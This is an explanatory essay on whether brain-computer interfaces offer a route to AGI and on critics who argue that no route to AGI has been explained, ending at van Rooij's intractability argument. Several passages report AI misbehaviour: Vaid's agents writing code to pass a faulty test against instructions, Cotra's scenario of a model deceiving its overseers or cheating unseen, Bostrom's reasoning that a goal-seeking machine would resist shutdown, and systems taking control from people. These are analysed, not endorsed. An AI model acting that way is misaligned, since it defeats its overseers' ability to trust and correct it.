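Brain-computer interfaces connect a living brain to a machine instead of copying a dead brain. Writers on AI have made three claims about these devices: they could make people superintelligent, they could help people keep pace with AI, and their recordings could help engineers build AGI. People often treat these as one claim, but only the third describes a way to build a generally intelligent machine.

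### Reading and writing signals

An interface that reads the brain records the electrical activity of neurons, and software infers from it what the person is trying to do. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. He can barely speak, but when he tries, neurons there still fire in patterns that depend on the sounds he is attempting.

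Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these patterns into a probability for each sound of English. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the computer shows them on a screen. The man moves a mouse pointer by imagining moving his right hand. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

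An electrode writes to a brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Deep brain stimulation uses this to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes to restore sight by stimulating the visual cortex. The first implant went into a blind cat, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* still lists the human trial as upcoming. Speech implants only read brain activity. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, they don't stimulate the brain to give the user feedback, so the user still has to see or hear the computer's replies.

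### Bostrom's case against the route

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered brain implants that would give people a computer's perfect recall and fast arithmetic, and thought them unlikely to produce superintelligence. One reason was that the surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A paralysed person might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return, and can already get most of what an implant might offer by using an ordinary computer.

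Upgrading implants is also a problem. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on brain emulation, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that replacing an old implant means going to hospital to have it taken out of your brain. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, hopes to avoid this by using methods such as ultrasound instead of putting implants into brain tissue, according to staff quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). If these methods work well enough, the need for surgery will be much less of an objection.

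It won't affect Bostrom's other argument, that the brain's own processing is the bottleneck. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large area of cortex interprets them. Sending in more data would do little to speed up thought unless the rest of the brain could also handle it. Upgrading nearly all of the brain would take what Bostrom calls a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for AGI. Anyone who could build one could run it on an ordinary computer, without surgery.

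Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another's brains. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own format. Software can learn one person's format, as the speech decoder did. But researchers can train and test that decoder by asking the man to say particular sentences, so they know what the output should be. They have no correct output to compare against for an idea that the person has not put into words.

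### Communication rates in 2026

More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies, up from 21 in January. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that in November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental. Musk said that 10% to 15% of its roughly one thousand electrodes were working in the first recipient, and 39% were working in the second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*.

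Speech and typing rates usually come in words per minute. A rough conversion to bits assumes five characters to a word and one bit per character, since context makes most letters easy to guess:

bits per second ≈ words per minute × 5 / 60

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing with the fingers | Up to 22 | 1.8 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3 |
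| Neuralink, typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, attempted speech, record in a 2023 trial | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |

The finger-typing result comes from two participants in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), and the everyday speech rate comes from Card's participant. The smartphone, conversation and record speech rates come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field. The system that set the record had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and got a quarter of the words wrong, which makes the record less impressive. The system used by Card's participant was also less accurate at higher speed. In tests, it got over 99% of words right at 31 words a minute when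 he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% at 50 words a minute when he mouthed the words silently.

Cursor control is measured separately, by how quickly the user selects targets in a grid. A correct choice among 36 targets conveys about 5 bits. Card's participant managed 2.9 bits per second, equivalent to one such choice every 1.8 seconds. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that, by Neuralink's own figures, its users have exceeded 10 bits per second, whereas able-bodied people with a mouse typically manage 8 to 10. Neuralink submitted its first human study, covering three patients, to a medical journal in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Sends Human Trial Data for Peer Review* (2025).

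*Think Fast*, from the competitor Paradromics, claims a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second on a benchmark that the company designed. Paradromics tested the device in sheep, using the signals to identify which sounds the animals were hearing. The result shows how much information the electrodes can pick up, but not how quickly a person could compose a message with them. The company has since implanted its device in a first trial participant, who has difficulty speaking.

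So the best implants are catching up with healthy hands and mouths. It is much less clear that they could go far beyond them, because a person still has to decide what to say or where to click. A player in Twenty Questions takes a few seconds to think of one object out of perhaps a million (2^20, or 20 bits), which is 10 bits per second at most. If deliberate thought is generally that slow, output was never holding it back by much, which is what Bostrom's argument would suggest.

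### The argument for merging with AI

Musk thinks the problem is the slow connection between people and computers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, recorded in 2024, he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a day, while an AI could communicate at terabits per second. To the AI, a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink therefore aims, in the long term, to create a symbiosis between people and AI through a faster connection. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), Musk said in September 2026 that anything that speeds up human communication would also improve the alignment of people and machines. In an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also gave a political reason, which was to stop anyone from monopolising intelligence.

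Musk guessed in 2024 that the connection between brains and computers might reach a megabit per second in five years. That would be a 100,000-fold increase from 10 bits per second, and less than three of those years remain.

He answers the point about slow thought by saying that much of the brain's work is compressing ideas into a few words, which the listener then has to unpack. A direct link might skip this step, though he concedes that compression may be good for people because it forces them to work out what matters. The bigger difficulty is that present devices for speech and cursor control read the motor cortex, where the brain is already preparing movements of the mouth or hand, so the compression has mostly happened. To skip it, an interface would have to read the idea itself, and training it to do that is very hard without an answer key.

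Connecting brains to computers would also help with alignment less than it may seem. A system that knew more about what its user wanted would misunderstand fewer requests. But Musk's example assumes an AI that is already willing to serve people. In a scenario like Cotra's, the danger is a system that understands its overseers well and deceives them. A faster connection would not make such a system honest, and a connection that could also write to the brain would give it a new way to influence people.

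Some of Bostrom's readers gave a different argument for merging, that a hybrid could combine the strengths of humans and AI. One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a person and an AI together would be at least as capable as a human in every area, while an AI alone would fall short in several. Chess used to be the favourite example, since a competent player with a laptop could beat both grandmasters and much larger computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Another commenter objected that most of the superintelligence in a human-AI team would come from the AI.

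For now the hybrid argument holds up well in research, where people still supply much of the judgement that agents lack. But those people work with keyboards and screens, and Musk himself says that anyone with a phone and a laptop is already a cyborg. The argument therefore supports teams of people and AI, and an implant would have to improve on how those teams already communicate. It might save time for someone who issues many short commands, but it would help less with reading and judging an agent's work, which takes thought.

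In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that enhancing human cognition would not enable people "to keep up with the machines", because the physical limits are much higher for computers than for brains. He argued that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He still thought it would be better, on balance, for more capable people to manage the transition.

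### Training AI on brain recordings

Interfaces could contribute to AGI without making anyone smarter if AI systems could learn something from recordings of brain activity that they don't learn from text. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with speech models, using a method called brain-tuning that needs no implant. Volunteers listen to recorded speech in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a rough measure of brain activity. The researchers then adjust a pretrained speech model so that its internal activity predicts the scans better.

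The method changes the models. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), the final layers came to represent more of the speech's meaning and less of its sound. The model also got better at predicting the brain activity of people whose scans were not used to train it. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports better performance on the more complex speech tasks, which is closer to what an AI developer would want.

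*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) provides the most informative comparison, between speech models tuned on brain scans and speech models tuned with a language model as the guide. The brain-tuned models never did worse than the original on other tasks, and they improved as the amount of data grew. With enough data from several people, they matched the models tuned with a language model, so a developer could get the same gain without brain scans. This suggests that the scans mainly supplied knowledge about meaning, which language models already have.

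Brain data might still contain something that text lacks, such as how people perceive scenes or judge which problems are worth pursuing. These experiments don't test that, and there is very little data to train on. Card's participant produced almost 2 million words in nearly two years. Matching the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's training data would take more than 7 million people using such a device for as long as he did. Recordings of neurons contain much more information than the words, but they cover only a tiny part of the brain. An implant with a thousand electrodes has one electrode for every 86 million neurons in the brain.

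Brain recordings could also help AI indirectly, by contributing to brain-like AI or emulation. So far, AI has helped brain-computer interfaces more than they have helped AI. Card and colleagues got their highest accuracy after they switched to a transformer like those in language models, and OpenAI expects AI to interpret the weak and noisy signals of future interfaces (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026).

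### Who still proposes this route

Technical accounts of how AGI might arrive now rarely mention brain-computer interfaces. Eth's 2017 comparison of routes omits them, as do Genewein and colleagues' four pathways to superintelligence. Longterm Wiki's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* judges that the technology is developing too slowly to affect how transformative AI turns out.

The engineer Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, is one of the few who still make it central. In response to the risk that AI becomes superintelligent, he proposes that people become superintelligent too, through faster and faster connections to computers. He calls this "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he said "the sky's the limit" when asked how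 much room there is above human intelligence. That may be true of intelligence in general, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's objection that the biological part of the system would remain slow.

Musk and Altman are the route's best-known supporters, and both run companies that build AI. Merge Labs describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", and Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley call the moment when the two become one "the Merge". Musk and McConaghy both assume that somebody will build advanced AI by other means, and they propose brain-computer interfaces as a way for people to live with it.

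## The objection that no route has been explained

Some critics think that proposals like these don't explain the route to AGI. Warnings about AGI start from today's language models and end with a machine that people can't control, and the critics see little in between except the expectation that progress will continue. An engineer who warns that a bridge is about to collapse has to point to the cracked girder. By the same standard, a writer who warns about AGI should explain what the machine will be able to do, which process will give it those abilities, and why it would then act against anyone.

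In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller (2025) argues that the warnings rest on three linked mistaken assumptions: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have human traits such as a will of its own, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited power over resources and institutions. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, made the argument earlier in a white paper, which the project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises. The journal article's subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

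### Whether AGI means anything

The argument is that nobody can describe a route to AGI if nobody can say what it is. In the 2024 version, Mueller called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes".

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces the term "AGI" to a book title. In 2001, some researchers wanted a name for machines with the full range of human abilities, because people were using "artificial intelligence" for everything from chess programs to spam filters. They rejected "real AI", and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A few years later they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997.

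*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings that machine learning researchers give to "general". A general system might handle many kinds of task or many kinds of data. It might succeed on data unlike anything in its training, or do things that surprise people. A system can improve in one of these ways and not in the others, so a claim that models are becoming "more general" is vague unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call putting this off "generality debt", after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later.

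The confusion was evident in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, said it did not claim that Astra was AGI. 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), which also collects Astra's scores, reports that Sam Altman had called the term extremely vague not long before.

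| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's adapter | Discover the rules of unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Solve very difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Discover the rules of unfamiliar games | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
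| AutomationBench | Carry out office processes | 41.4% |

Astra could count as a success if AGI is defined by the ability to learn new things, but not if it is defined by useful work. Even under the first definition, the verdict depends on the set-up, because OpenAI's adapter raises the model's score on the same games by 37 points by letting it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Whether it is fair to count that gain depends on whether the definition covers only the model or also the software around it.

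Vagueness about AGI has also had commercial consequences. From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that the companies had privately set the threshold at systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat writes that the companies replaced the clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

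Better definitions might not help much. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sort existing definitions into three groups and find a serious flaw in each. Some define AGI by its effect on the world, such as OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But an AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run trials on patients, so whether a system meets the definition depends on what people permit as well as on what it can do. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test because nobody can observe understanding directly. Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage developers to train for the benchmark.

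Kapoor and Narayanan also contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and its effects on the world were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that no particular level of ability will mark a turning point for AGI, and that businesses will take decades to reorganise around what the technology can do.

This is a good reason to ignore announcements that AGI has arrived, but it doesn't show that there is no route. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but someone who keeps adding sand will still end up with one. Risk writers can also name the ability that worries them instead of using the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project does this with its "automated coder", which is a meaningful milestone even if it may be hard to forecast.

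Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that careful definitions, such as the five performance levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, can reduce some of the confusion, but they still want researchers to abandon AGI as a goal. They argue that it concentrates effort on one vision of the field and that the word attracts too much hype. These are arguments about what researchers should aim for, so a company that ignores them could still build a dangerous machine.

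A critic who says that "AGI" has no meaning cannot consistently claim that AGI is impossible, or a century away, because those claims would have no meaning either. Mueller's argument is easier to defend as the claim that the usual definitions are bad and that writers have not shown how a machine would meet any reasonable one.

### The monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He said they believed that their programs lay on a continuum with AI at the far end, so any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Climbing a 30-metre tree does bring the monkey closer, by about one part in 13 million of the distance, but finding taller trees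 won't get it to the Moon.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists many people who made the mistake. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Others described Deep Blue, GPT-3 and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as first steps.

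Mitchell blames several habits of thought. People judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them, so they underestimate perception and common sense, which they use without noticing. They also take the names of tests too literally. When a program beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although a program can score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

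In a forum discussion of Mitchell's paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Richard Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, since it could pick up new tasks from a few examples.

The evidence since then favours Ngo. One test of whether a method is a step on a route or a climb up a tree is whether extending it lets it do tasks nobody designed it for. IBM could have made Deep Blue a thousand times faster and it would still only have played chess. Developers extended GPT-3's method with more computation and reinforcement learning, and the resulting models write software, prove theorems and do calculations in theoretical physics. In 2021 Mitchell cited Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that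 AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s as an example of the field's optimism. By most definitions the prediction was still too early, but it no longer looks foolish.

Mitchell has since revised the argument in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review that accepts that AI has made large advances and concentrates on how uneven they are. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but a model may not be. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

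This objection is stronger than Dreyfus's because those who make it accept that models are moving along something like a continuum, and deny only that anyone can tell from a few impressive results how far is left to go. Astra's record in physics fits this view, since it excels at calculations but fails at most research projects. However, the recent rise in vision scores on Kelly and colleagues' test suggests that some of this unevenness is shrinking.

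Mitchell's 2021 paper also disputes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. It quotes Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match a brain and adds, "No body needed!" Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on bodies and emotions, and doubts that anyone can separate pure reasoning from them. In 2026, systems without bodies proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Bodies may still matter more for perception and everyday judgement, where models are weaker.

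Mitchell ended the 2021 paper by asking how researchers could assess real progress towards human-level AI. METR's time horizon is a serious attempt at an answer, but it is based almost entirely on software work. The first-step objection therefore still applies to anyone who extrapolates from programming and mathematics to all other kinds of work.

### Where the machine's goals come from

Nick Bostrom argued that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", and illustrated this with a superintelligence that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips. The argument is only that such a machine is possible. It doesn't explain how a machine would come to have a goal, or why it would act on one without instructions. Mueller thinks writers on AI risk fill this gap by attributing human qualities, such as autonomy and a wish to survive, to machines.

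Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to have a fear of death like the one evolution gave animals. If the machine is trying to make paperclips and can plan, it can work out that it will make fewer of them after somebody switches it off. A machine with almost any other goal would resist being switched off for the same reason. But Bostrom does have to assume that the machine pursues a goal at all, and that it does so over a long period and across many situations.

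In 2014 that was a large assumption. Today developers deliberately build in much of this autonomy, because customers want software that finishes a job without supervision, so nobody needs to derive it from a theory of intelligence. Developers train models to earn rewards, then put them in a scaffold that keeps them working towards whatever the user asked for.

It is harder to explain why a machine would keep a goal that its developers didn't intend. In Vaid's experiments, many agents wrote code to pass a faulty test although their instructions forbade it, so training can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. But cheating on a test is very different from holding a secret aim for months. Mueller could reasonably call the cheating an engineering fault that better instructions and rewards would fix. Cotra would answer that better rewards may only teach a capable model to cheat where nobody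 can see it. Both are predictions about future models, and neither follows from how gradient descent works.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a related distinction in AI Snake Oil, between capability and power. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability. It also includes ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if people let it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to keep AI under supervision because careless use is expensive, and they want regulation to reinforce this.

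An account of how AI leads to catastrophe therefore has to include a step in which people hand over control or a system takes it from them. The handover is easier to imagine now that OpenAI's researchers hand many tasks to agents. The researchers still step in often on the longer tasks, but supervision gets harder as the amount of work grows.

### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected to AI safety research. In 2015 he compared proposals for controlling AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He thought nobody could design protection for a machine without knowing what kind of machine it would be. He still gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2062.

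The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, looked for the source of this disagreement. Littman said AGI was many breakthroughs away and could not come from existing methods. He had worked with deep learning and found it more brittle than he expected, because results often depended on setting many parameters just right. He also complained that writers on AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but had not been tested against the world. jefftk asked what would be worth working on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering, a possibility Christiano called prosaic AGI. Littman found this so far from what he believed that he struggled to answer.

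Littman explained part of the reason in an email afterwards. Physicists can work out what happens when more energy or gravity is concentrated in one place, but he thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a similar physical quantity and expect more computation to produce more of it. The scaling laws have since shown a regular relation between computation and prediction error. The relation between prediction error and the ability to do a job is much less regular, so his warning still applies to that part of the argument.

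Safety research has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues published their backflip experiment in 2017, the year of that conversation, and developers later used the same method of learning from human judgements to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. A method tested on a simple system thus worked on a more advanced one. Research on idealised agents such as AIXI, which no computer can run, has been much less useful for the models that people built.

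Littman was right that safety research benefits from working with real systems, but wrong that the systems of 2017 were too different from later ones to be useful. His objection is much weaker for language models now that researchers can test their ideas on agents that carry out long tasks. It is still a fair challenge to someone like Byrnes, who is trying to make a learning algorithm safe before anyone knows what that algorithm is.

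### Research that takes the machine for granted

Some risk researchers openly leave out the route. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. To judge the real danger, they would have to predict what future AI systems will be able to do, which they place outside the paper's scope. They therefore assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and take no position on whether such an agent is realistic.

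The argument they analyse has four parts. First, people can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone. Fourth, a powerful enough agent could get round any restrictions, for instance by manipulating people or building other machines to act for it.

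Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test this. A model in which the agent chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless, for example, because it builds in the human concepts that are hard to specify. They suspect that any adequate model would be too complicated to analyse, so current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real.

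They explain their approach with a story about Alice, who has built a rocket, and Bob, who says it will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. The two can discuss what a model of the flight must contain without knowing whether Bob is right. This is a sensible way to study an argument, but Alice already has a rocket, whereas nobody has an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation. The hypothesis also concerns only that extreme case. It gives no estimate of how much optimisation would be dangerous, so we can't use it to judge whether a system at the level of a skilled adult would be near the threshold.

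Here the complaint about missing routes is simply correct, and Kovarik and colleagues don't pretend otherwise. Their work concerns one factor in a product:

risk = chance that people build the machine × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose the second factor is 20%. If the chance of building the machine is 5%, the overall risk is 1%, and if the chance is 50%, the risk is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the overall risk can depend on the chance of building the machine, which such research leaves out. Barrett and Baum's fault tree also leaves it out, because it starts from somebody building a self-improving program. It is therefore a mistake to cite work of this kind as evidence that the machine is coming.

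### Preparing without a map

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) contains the longest catalogue of replies. It sorts objections by type of error, which assumes from the start that they are mistaken, and its replies vary in quality. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report the view that nobody can see how to get from current AI to AGI, and that present methods may not scale. They concede that this "may be true", but argue that people should prepare anyway, because developing safety measures could take longer than developing the machine.

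Some AI risk writers compare waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. But people know that houses burn and roughly how often, whereas the probability of AGI is in dispute. If a mere possibility were enough to justify preparation, people would have to prepare for every disaster that anyone could describe. So these writers need some evidence that the chance is more than negligible, even if they don't need to explain a complete route.

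In 2015 or 2017 that evidence was mostly general argument and expert opinion. By the end of 2026 it also includes measured trends in what agents can do, and companies are spending tens of billions of dollars a year trying to build AGI. A person can doubt that these efforts will succeed and still think the chance high enough to matter. Many AI researchers seem to hold a similar view. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, and that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

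Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less convincing on Littman's airbag analogy. They point to the many publications on AI safety as proof that the work is possible, but Littman knew that such work existed and complained that nobody could tell whether it was progress. Their better answer is that AI systems already operate in the world, so safety research has something to work on and can improve along with them.

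Another reply is that engineers often build things before anyone understands them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines. Gradient descent makes this easier, because it finds a working network without anyone designing its parts. So the lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't rule out a route to artificial general intelligence.

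But alchemy is an example on the other side. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who in 1977 compared AI to medieval alchemy, where people mixed substances and watched what happened. Winograd meant this partly as encouragement, since the alchemists' experience later helped chemists develop a real theory. But the alchemists wanted to turn lead into gold, which no amount of mixing could have done. Newcomen could also see whether each engine pumped more water than the last. AI developers are in Newcomen's position when they can measure the ability they want, as in software and mathematics, and closer to the alchemists' when they can't, as in open-ended work.

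In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger avoided the question of generality by defining a different threshold. They called an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Such a system might be very good at developing technology or influencing people but poor at many ordinary human tasks, so it could be a concern before anyone settles what AGI means or fixes every weakness in AI perception.

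Critch and Krueger's reply answers the definitional objection well. It also shortens the list of missing abilities, since a system that can't count coffee mugs reliably might still be dangerous. But it replaces one route with another, and writers still have to explain how a system would become unstoppable. That could be harder to show than general competence, since many generally competent people are easy to stop. The reply works best where a narrow ability could plausibly have very large effects by itself, as with AI that speeds up AI research.

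### What a critic should ask to see

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objected that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in any AI system, sixty years after Good described an intelligence explosion. He wrote that people had invented every major new design since 2023 and that progress followed smooth curves that depended on human spending. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold.

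The MMLU figures are weak evidence because the leading models already scored too close to the maximum to improve much. El Louadi's other observations were reasonable when he made them, but the later reports from OpenAI and METR suggest that AI has begun to contribute to its own improvement. His main claim still stands if "sustained" means accelerating without more people and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues think is not yet happening.

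The best-explained route to AGI is not necessarily the most likely one. Brain emulation has the most complete explanation of any route, but it is probably decades away. Language models became useful before anyone could explain why they work as well as they do. A critic who shows that a route is unexplained has shown that forecasts about it are uncertain, which means AGI could also arrive sooner than expected.

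After the results of 2025 and 2026, the objection is most convincing when it concerns particular abilities that models still lack. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use a definition that divides general intelligence into separate mental abilities and scores a model on each. By this measure, the models of the time were about halfway to AGI, and they say ordinary research and engineering should supply most of the rest. A sceptic can dispute the definition or how it weights the abilities, but can also ask what is supposed to produce each missing ability.

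To answer the objection satisfactorily, developers would have to name a training method for each missing ability, show that it works in a small model, and predict how much it will help a larger one. They would have to publish the prediction before training the larger model, and outsiders would have to test the result on tasks the developers had not seen. Without the prediction, a success would show that the ability was possible but not that anyone understood how to produce it.

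Research judgement would be a good skill to try this on, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not start again even when the criticism called for it. A developer could announce a method for teaching agents when to abandon a failing approach, then let the original researchers grade the next model on new questions from several fields. To test learning on the job, the developer could put an agent in one office for six months and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If the agent improved about as much as the developer had predicted, critics could no longer say that the route was only a rising line on a chart, because they would have a mechanism to examine.

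## Attempts to prove that learning cannot reach human-level intelligence

Some critics argue that building AGI is mathematically impossible. One group argues that learning human behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computation. Another argues that a mind is too complex a system to model on a computer.

### What intractability means

A problem can be solvable in principle but take far too long to solve in practice. Suppose a host needs a guest list that meets several conditions, each requiring at least one of three choices, such as inviting Ann, inviting Bob or leaving out Carl. Checking a finished list is quick, but finding one that meets every condition may mean trying a great many, because each extra person doubles the number of possible lists. The table assumes a computer that tries a billion lists a second.

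| People | Possible lists | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 60 | 10^18 | 37 years |
| 90 | 10^27 | 39 billion years |

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^3, which is only 729,000 for 90 people. Some methods for the guest-list problem are faster than trying every list, but nobody has found a tractable one. The problem is "NP-hard", which means that a tractable method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no tractable method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

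A problem that is intractable in its hardest cases can still have easy special cases. A computer can solve the guest list quickly if every condition names only two people. Given "invite Ann or Bob", leaving Ann out means inviting Bob, which may settle the next decision, so the computer can follow the chain of consequences. If each condition names three people, the computer still has a choice to make after leaving Ann out, and these choices multiply from one condition to the next.

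### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that making a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of error-free examples of what people do in different situations. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and must find a program that behaves roughly as people do and fits in the available memory. The paper grants that such a program exists, so the only difficulty is finding it.

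In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s. A program that chose at random would be human-like |B_s|/|B| of the time. Ingenia's program A has to do slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, and that situations are 100 bits long (n = 100). Random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and with a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. The learning method can even fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these weak requirements on purpose, reasoning that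 if even meeting them is intractable, building a real human-level system must be harder.

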